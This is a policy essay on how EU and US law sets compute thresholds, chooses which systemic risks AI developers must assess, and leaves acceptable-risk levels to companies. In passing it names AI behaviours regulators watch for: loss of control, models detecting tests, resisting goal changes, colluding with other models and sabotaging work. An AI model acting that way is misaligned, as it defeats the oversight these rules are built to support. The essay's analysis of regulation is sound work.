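The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and contained no compute threshold. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers turned to the models themselves. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and that November they proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules. France and Germany each had a model developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

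The compromise applied the stricter rules only to the most capable models. Spain, which was chairing the national governments' side of the talks, proposed in the draft of 28 November that these rules cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The agreement of 8 December lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and made the number of business users one of the criteria for designating individual models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the thresholds discussed during the talks ranged from 10^21 to 10^26.

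There was some technical precedent for 10^26. A July 2023 research paper had offered it as an example of a simple rule for finding potentially dangerous models, and President Biden used it that October in an executive order that has since been revoked. The grounds for 10^25 are less clear. The Act's explanatory passage justifies using compute as an approximation of a model's capabilities, but gives no reason for choosing this amount. Erben and colleagues think the aim was probably to cover the most advanced models of the time.

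Estimates by the research group Epoch AI fit that explanation. They put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model announced by then, at 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered no known model in December 2023, while 10^25 covered a handful. The science was the same for both thresholds, so the negotiators had to decide whether the strictest rules should apply to existing products or only to future ones.

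### Too high or too low?

Two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, objected in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that the threshold was too high. He wanted it lowered to 10^24 so that the rules would cover models such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already posed safety and cybersecurity risks. He cited an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that compliance would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of developing such models.

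Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the rules would cover, expected the opposite problem. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he converted the thresholds into dollar costs. Reaching 10^25 operations would take a single Nvidia H100 chip about 3.5 million hours. At $2 an hour, that is $7 million, or about $10 million with an allowance for bugs and failed runs. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $104 million. Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run by early 2024, but many had spent more than $10 million, so he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated.

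The number of models above the threshold has grown. Epoch AI's latest count has 33, plus another 22 that Epoch cannot confidently rule out. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the true number must now be higher. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

### The campaign to raise the line

Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government asked the Commission in January 2025 to update the threshold before the rules took effect that August. In its submission on the guidelines, industry asked for a threshold of 10^26 by the same date. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wanted regular revisions and, in the long term, a test based on what models can do.

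By July, Germany had joined France in asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Epoch AI puts Mistral's two largest models of the time at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI risk, also supported a revision, so the campaign was not only about commercial interests.

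Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 too, while acknowledging that where to put the line and when to move it are "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective". Their main reason was that the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, can properly examine only a limited number of models, and they thought it should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. At 10^25 it would also have to deal with older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26.

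They also suggested that the threshold could rise automatically as developers train larger models, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of capability has to lower it over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. A regulator who wants to examine only the leading models has to raise it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but it also names better algorithms as a reason to adjust the threshold, which would favour lowering it.

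The European Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, it had still not committed to a change, and tens more models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to deal with other problems, such as missing technical standards (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The threshold was apparently still 10^25 in early December.

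The Act's threshold is a provisional limit, like the one suggested in the letter to *Minerva*, but the Act sets no date for revising it. Meanwhile, the rules cover more models every month, though no one has decided that they should.

### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state on regulating advanced AI.

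*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, describes compute as the most attractive of the thresholds based on the resources used to make a model, but says it usually works best in combination with other measures. It describes thresholds based on test results or a model's actual effects on society as promising but harder to use in practice. The report is sceptical of thresholds based on general features of the company, since a small developer can build a powerful model. It also says the state should be able to update its thresholds, and it takes no position on any particular bill.

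In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator as the one he had vetoed. Legislators kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but added a test of company size. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators added the revenue test late in the negotiations, in amendments that also removed a requirement for independent audits.

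New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June with a test based on spending. The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. A model distilled from one above the threshold would count if its computing cost more than $5 million. Before signing the bill in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and added that law's $500 million revenue test.

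| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26, with a computing cost above $100 million |
| Company size | No test | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for such models |
| Harm the law is meant to prevent | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |

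Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold but below both American ones, even though Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would face the EU's full duties but only California's lighter ones.

A court can apply the American definitions of harm by counting deaths and adding up damage, while the European definition includes harm to "society as a whole", which is hard to quantify. But no study shows that a catastrophe starts at 51 victims instead of 101. California's definition covers only certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Discrimination against millions of job applicants would not qualify, however large the total loss.

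### What measurement can settle

How well compute predicts capability is an empirical question, and there is fairly good evidence that it does so for broad comparisons. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more compute tended to predict text better. The relationship is weaker for average scores on practical tasks, and compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. A regulator can therefore learn less from compute about one dangerous skill, such as designing a virus, than about general ability.

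Epoch AI tested the relationship between compute and performance by estimating training compute from benchmark scores for models whose actual compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but scored like a model that had taken 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

The link between training compute and a model's abilities may also be weakening. Some models now improve their answers by doing more computing when a user asks a question, and distillation transfers abilities from large models to small ones. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) warned in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that training compute may soon be a poor proxy for risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the project behind the paper, but Erben and colleagues, who still favour a compute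 threshold, describe many of the same problems.

Benchmarks measure capability more directly than compute does, but models soon score too high for the benchmarks to distinguish them, and developers don't know the results until they have trained the model. Developers can calculate compute in advance, which is largely why *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as a first filter for finding models that regulators should examine more closely. Even the industry submission, which preferred capability testing, accepted compute for now because it offers legal certainty.

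Better measurements would reduce the number of misclassified models, but they would not determine which mistakes matter more. If the threshold is too low, companies pay for evaluations of harmless models and officials have less time for dangerous ones. If it is too high, the public bears the risk of a model that nobody was required to check. Hacker considered the first mistake cheap, at 1 per cent of development costs, while France and Germany were more concerned about the burden on their own firms. Part of this disagreement is factual, and measuring what compliance costs a company like Mistral could help resolve it. The rest is about which mistake is worse, the same problem of inductive risk that Douglas described in the rat tumour studies.

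A high threshold is less dangerous in Europe because the Commission can still designate a worrying model that falls below it. California's SB 53 gives officials no such power. They can recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

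## The EU Code of Practice: which harms count as systemic risk

A company whose model falls into the AI Act's systemic-risk category must assess and reduce the systemic risks the model creates. The Act defines these risks broadly enough to include a biological attack, a rigged election and perhaps biased hiring. Companies need a more specific list, and independent experts wrote one as part of the Code of Practice.

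### How the experts wrote the Code

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover companies' duties, including the "type and nature" of the systemic risks they must look for. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints the article in full. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the AI Office to invite developers and national authorities to take part, with support from civil society, academics and other experts. It did not specify who would write the text or how to settle disagreements.

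The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and aimed for a mix of genders and countries. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk. Of these three, Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing the risks, Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce them, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies should govern them.

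Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, but only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, with support from the AI Office. The other participants could answer polls during online meetings, send in questions and fill in a questionnaire about each draft. According to MediaLaws, only ten people, selected in advance, could speak at each meeting. Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs.

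The chairs started with 427 responses to a public consultation, then received 354 written submissions on the first draft, from November 2024, and 336 on the second, from December. People had two weeks to comment on the first draft and less than three weeks on the third, published in March 2025. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, more than two months late and about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models took effect.

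### Approval and signatures

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the 27 national governments, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign have to show their compliance another way.

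The Act also lets the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a stronger form of approval that involves a committee of national governments. In August 2025 the Commission issued only an opinion. National representatives had met the chairs during the drafting, but unlike governments approving an IPCC summary, they did not approve the list of risks line by line.

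The European Commission initially named 26 signatories, according to Kroet (2025). A later Commission list has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as it had announced it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

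Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code's "over-reach will throttle the development and deployment" of advanced models in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta still has to obey the AI Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

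### Six risks, then five, then four

The chairs changed the list of systemic risks in every draft. In the table, "compulsory" means that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must treat the risk as systemic. "Must consider" means that a company has to think about the risk but may conclude that its model does not pose it, or does not pose it on a systemic scale.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
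|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
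| Illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Must consider |
| Violations of privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Left open | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Major accidents | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six compulsory risks but gave no criteria for choosing them. The chairs asked participants to suggest criteria, propose further risks and advise on AI-generated sexual images. The entry on manipulation was very broad at this stage, covering election interference, disinformation, a loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

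In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs merged automated AI research into the entry on losing control. They worried that models doing AI research could speed up the development of more powerful models in unpredictable ways. They also narrowed manipulation to large-scale campaigns and limited discrimination to what a model does by itself, excluding deliberate misuse by users.

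The third draft moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. The list also included major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and harm to democratic processes, so rights were not the only interest treated as optional. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, called the list "shockingly broad". Two of the three were taking part in the drafting, and Caroli had helped to write the AI Act as a European Parliament staff member.

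### What companies must do under the final text

After many complaints, the chairs gave rights a larger place in the final Code, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. A company now identifies systemic risks in four steps:

1. It lists the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It has to draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the environment, as well as concentration of power and public mental health, which the second draft's list did not mention.
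2. It examines the nature and causes of each risk, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which have to be specific to high-impact capabilities.
4. It adds the four compulsory risks, whatever it found in the first three steps.

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model ranks job applicants with foreign names below equally qualified applicants without them. The developer has to put discrimination on its initial list. But if older and weaker models are just as biased, the developer can argue that the problem is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop discrimination at the third step. The developer can't drop loss of control, even if it considers the danger remote.

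Providers must treat some harms to democracy as systemic risks, because the final entry, on manipulation, covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The entry lists damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as possible results. Harm to public debate that involves no manipulation, such as flooding it with unreliable text, would have to qualify through the first three steps.

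The final Code lets each company decide whether risks to fundamental rights are systemic, but it already classifies the other four risks as systemic. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI and took part in the drafting, welcomed the final list in *GPAI Code of Practice*. It was too generous in writing that the Code no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary. However, a company that ignores discrimination altogether would now break its commitments, which was less clear under the third draft.

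### Why discrimination lost its place

The chairs published their criteria for selecting systemic risks with the second draft. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it develops quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse or could be caused by only a few people. The practical criteria were whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a developer can assess it and whether somebody has already shown how to assess it.

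An engineered virus closely fits the criteria about the nature of harm. Discrimination usually fits them less well, because it builds up through many separate decisions, which a court can sometimes reverse. Slow harms can also be serious, so giving priority to fast and irreversible ones is a value choice, though many people would share it. The practical criteria also favour harms that companies have already studied. ALLAI observed that the Code largely formalises the existing safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

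However, the chairs had used the same criteria in December to draw up a list that included discrimination, so the criteria alone did not settle the matter. In March they gave another reason. They acknowledged the optional risks were serious but thought other laws would address them better, including the Act's own rules on finished AI products and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

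The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, examined those laws one by one in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025):

- The AI Act's main protections for rights apply to "high-risk" products such as recruitment software. A product can use a systemic-risk model without falling into that category. Even when it does, the firm selling the product usually can't redesign the model inside it.
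- Data protection law covers some models but not others, and regulators decide case by case.
- The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The law on digital markets applies to a few very large companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights at all.

Lawyers can check these legal claims without agreeing on how important discrimination is. If CDT is right, the chairs' reason supports at most shortening the list of rights risks that companies must assess to those that no other law covers. CDT also pointed out the inconsistency that companies have to report serious incidents, including rights violations, but under the third draft would not have had to look for such risks beforehand.

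The chairs responsible for the safety chapter also read the Act's definition of systemic risk narrowly. In a statement published with the final Code, they wrote that the definition's core was risk "specific to capabilities that match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. They had therefore assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. On this reading, a harm that less advanced models cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects.

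Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues objected that a risk can also become systemic just because very many people use a model. They cited a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators took the same position. Both sides can quote the Act, because its definition requires a link to high-impact capabilities but also mentions a model's "reach". The chairs' reading was reasonable, though not the only reasonable one, because it follows the first condition quite closely.

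Even the narrow reading leaves an empirical question about whether discrimination gets worse as models improve. CDT cited research in which larger language models processed African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If other kinds of bias follow the same pattern, some discrimination is specific to advanced models and belongs on the list by the chairs' standard.

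### How much evidence a risk needs

CDT (2024) had complained about the first draft too, arguing that the list neglected proven harms to rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, made a similar argument but drew a different conclusion. It accepted cyber offence as a compulsory risk, because developers can describe plausible attacks and measure how much a model helps. In Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft, it objected to the other three:

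- On biological weapons, it quoted a study which found that current models "do not pose an immediate risk" and that assessing future ones would require better methods.
- On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that the most advanced models play a major part in online misinformation. It also complained that companies could define "harmful" for themselves.
- It considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and noted that much of the research cited in support came from companies that benefit when their models look powerful.

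Hugging Face wanted the chairs to make these three risks optional, at least until the next review of the Code. It had an interest in the outcome, since many developers who use its platform are small and would struggle to test for dangers that nobody knows how to measure. Large companies have the opposite interest, because they can afford such tests and may not mind a rule that their smaller competitors find hard to follow.

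These judgements about the evidence of early 2025 can go out of date quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The chairs had anticipated the objection that the evidence would change. In both the second draft and the final Code, they invoked the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before the science is complete, and told companies to take account of where the technology is heading.

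The disagreement is partly about inductive risk. A regulator that waits for proof that models help terrorists make a weapon may get that proof from an attack, but one that acts without proof may lead companies to spend a great deal of effort on a danger that never appears. This is less of a problem for discrimination, because researchers can measure it in existing models. Discrimination was the best-documented harm in the first draft's list, yet it became optional because the chairs ranked risks mostly by how closely they were tied to advanced capabilities and how severe the worst case would be, rather than by the strength of the evidence.

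### Complaints about who had influence

Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director responsible for fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society accused the Commission of giving a few American companies special treatment. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), they wrote that these companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Some people in the EU measured the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so threatening not to sign gave companies bargaining power. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

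Other participants support part of this account. ALLAI and MediaLaws both report that developers had workshops closed to civil society. The European Commission had said in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that it would share minutes of the earlier workshops with all participants. Outsiders can learn from minutes what a company asked for, but minutes do not give them the same chance to respond.

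Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues attributed the chairs' downgrading of rights to corporate pressure. They reported that a participant at a March workshop had defended lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. But company influence alone does not explain how the list changed. The chairs rejected Hugging Face's request to make three of the four remaining risks optional. In the last months, when developers supposedly had the best access, the chairs also moved discrimination and privacy from "optional" back to "must consider". Companies may have had more success with other parts of the Code, such as those that let them set their own limits on risk.

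Martin Ebers, a law professor, was more concerned about the lack of formal rules for drafting the Code. His article *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) compared the Code with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. An EU regulation governs how those bodies work, while the Code's drafters had only the few sentences of Article 56 to guide them. Many of the drafters were academics without legal training or experience of writing standards. Ebers also argued that the third draft added duties the legislators had never approved. For example, the Act requires companies to test their models, but the draft also required an outside assessment before release.

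In November and December 2024, the chairs presented their work to national experts, the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament. These meetings gave politicians a chance to object, but not control over the text. Ebers therefore went too far when he wrote that the process had no input from the Parliament or oversight from national governments.

He thought the chairs had demanded more than the Act requires, while CDT thought they had demanded less. Both could be right, because the chairs were turning a vague law into specific instructions and had to depart from somebody's reading of it at nearly every step.

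Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, looked for policy choices that the Act had left to officials. The AI Office decides whether a code is adequate, but the Act does not define "adequate". If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may, but need not, write common rules for all companies. The Commission may also give a code "general validity", another term the Act does not explain. Kutterer and Karathanasis suggested that it could work like a German mechanism that extends a collective wage agreement to employers who never signed it. The code's voluntary list of risks, written by 13 experts, would then also apply to companies that did not sign the code, such as Meta.

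This discretion weakens the usual defense of expert drafting, that a political body makes the final decision. The Commission did make the final decision on the Code, but it had few stated standards to apply and little time. It also had a strong reason to approve the Code, because rejecting it so close to the deadline would have left companies without guidance while the Commission wrote its own rules.

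The same deadline is also the best defence of the chairs, because legislators had given them less than a year to write rules for a technology that had barely existed when the Commission proposed the Act. In that time they published three full drafts, explained many of their changes and responded to more outside comment than most expert committees receive. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC, which took part from the beginning, welcomed the openness of the process. Chatham House, a British policy institute, called the process transparent and inclusive. It also wanted the AI Office to publish a report on the difficulties, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies.

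### Which decisions needed which experts

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, were hard to replace when it came to identifying possible causes of harm. The Code's list of these causes includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, its resistance to changes in its goals and its tendency to collude with other models. Few politicians or human rights lawyers would have thought of these, and a company that had never heard of them might not look for them.

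For most of the other entries, alignment researchers had no special advantage. Biologists and weapons specialists know more about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and security engineers know more about cyberattacks. Linguists and social scientists study bias. Lawyers are better placed to judge whether another law already covers a harm and what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means.

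None of these specialists could establish that one harm matters more than another. Suppose a hypothetical model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and also causes employers to reject 50,000 applicants a year because of their ethnicity. The attack risk averages 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. These numbers do not determine which problem a company should work on first.

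The chairs could have made both compulsory, as they had in December, but this would have meant more work for companies. So the decision to downgrade discrimination was partly a judgement about how much work Europe should require of AI developers for the sake of people who suffer discrimination.

In California, legislators decided that discrimination would not count as a catastrophic risk, and voters can hold them responsible for that decision. The EU's legislators included fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk, along with health and security, but left the detailed list to others. Appointed experts chose which four risks would be compulsory, and the Commission and the AI Board accepted their choice.

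In a note in the second draft, the AI Office had observed that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all companies, including those that never sign the Code, and suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. But the list stayed in an appendix to the experts' Code. If it had moved to the guidelines, the chairs could have supplied several possible lists, and the Commission would have had to choose one and defend it publicly.

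## Acceptable risk: who decides how much danger from AI is tolerable

Once a company knows which systemic risks to look for, it has to decide how much of each to accept. For nuclear power, the NRC's commissioners set the acceptable level at 0.1 per cent of the risk people already face. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the decision to each company, and the AI Office can check it.

### How a company sets its own limit

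Under the Code's safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a company must write a framework explaining how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company has to:

1. Define risk tiers that are measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
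2. Outline the safeguards it would need at each tier.
3. Forecast when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
5. Explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests miss something or people get around the safeguards.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

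Suppose a company defines three tiers for biological weapons. A first-tier model is no more helpful than a search engine, a second-tier model could help a beginner make a known pathogen, and a third-tier model could help an expert design a new one. Tests put the company's latest model in the second tier. The company adds filters that block dangerous questions, rates the remaining risk as "low" and releases the model. The Code allows ratings in words, so the company doesn't have to say whether "low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Tests can show which tier the model has reached and how often people get past the filters, but the company decides whether to accept the remaining risk, based on its own values.

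The Code requires companies to set their criteria in advance, but a company may still revise its framework if it records how and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The requirement therefore only partly prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, which is why CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it an important safeguard. Anthropic made a revision of this kind before the Code existed. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it amended a footnote so that its security standard for dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to its own history of the policy. The change may have been sensible, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

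Outsiders also see little of these decisions. CSET notes that companies have to publish summaries only for models that could be riskier than those already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

The AI Office receives the whole framework. Before a release it also gets a report in which the company justifies accepting the risks and describes the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If officials are not convinced, they can use a series of increasingly strong powers:

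- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

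The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers promises there, the Commission can make them legally binding. A company that refuses a request risks a fine.

None of these articles defines an acceptable level of risk. If the Commission thinks a risk is too high and the company disagrees, neither can cite a numerical limit, so officials have to make their own value judgment.

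The Commission has so far moved cautiously. According to Mätzler, its first formal requests, in August 2026, included extra questions for companies with systemic-risk models. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to Uuk, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in late November how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

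Checking a company's judgement also requires staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. In a November open letter, The Future Society, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

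### What the companies' frameworks specify

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The EU and 27 countries announced that they would do the same before the next summit in early 2025. But *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found that no major regulatory framework yet specifies in numbers how much risk is acceptable.

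OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented new ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not state an acceptable probability of such harm. Safeguards against misuse have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", but "material" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimize".

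Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports and sets rules for outside review of them. In its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible. This is an estimate of probability, but readers can't tell what "very low" means or how high the risk would have to be before the company stopped.

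*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework also relies on capabilities. The paper notes that capability thresholds do not replace estimates of risk, and that they imply an unstated tolerance for risk.

AI companies' capability thresholds resemble the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit on core damage, except that the commission's staff derived their limit from a safety goal. AI companies have no such goal, so outsiders can't check whether a threshold is set at the right level.

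### Comparing extinction with the nuclear safety goal

Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. We can compare this danger with a reactor accident by using the NRC's measure, one person's yearly risk of death. For a reactor, that risk is the yearly chance of an accident times the chance that the accident kills a particular neighbour. If an event would kill everyone, the second chance is 1, so each person's yearly risk equals the event's yearly probability.

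If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent over a century, spread evenly, the risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths is a thousand times lower, at 5 in 10 million a year.

| Chance of extinction over a century | Each person's yearly risk | Multiple of the nuclear goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| 0.005% | 5 in 10 million | 1 |

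The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its goal at a thousandth of the risk of dying in an accident. A 5 per cent chance of extinction is about as dangerous to an individual as all the accidents Americans faced in the 1980s, which makes it about a thousand times the commission's goal. Even if 5 per cent is a hundred times too high, the risk would still be about ten times the goal.

### What the comparison leaves out

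The figure of 5 per cent is the median opinion of AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years, so the figure includes some futures in which people survive. The median was also 5 per cent without the time limit, but it was 10 per cent among researchers asked specifically about such a disaster caused by people failing to control AI. Losing control is only one possible cause, so it can't be more likely than all the causes together. The wording of the question, or differences between the groups who answered, doubled the estimate.

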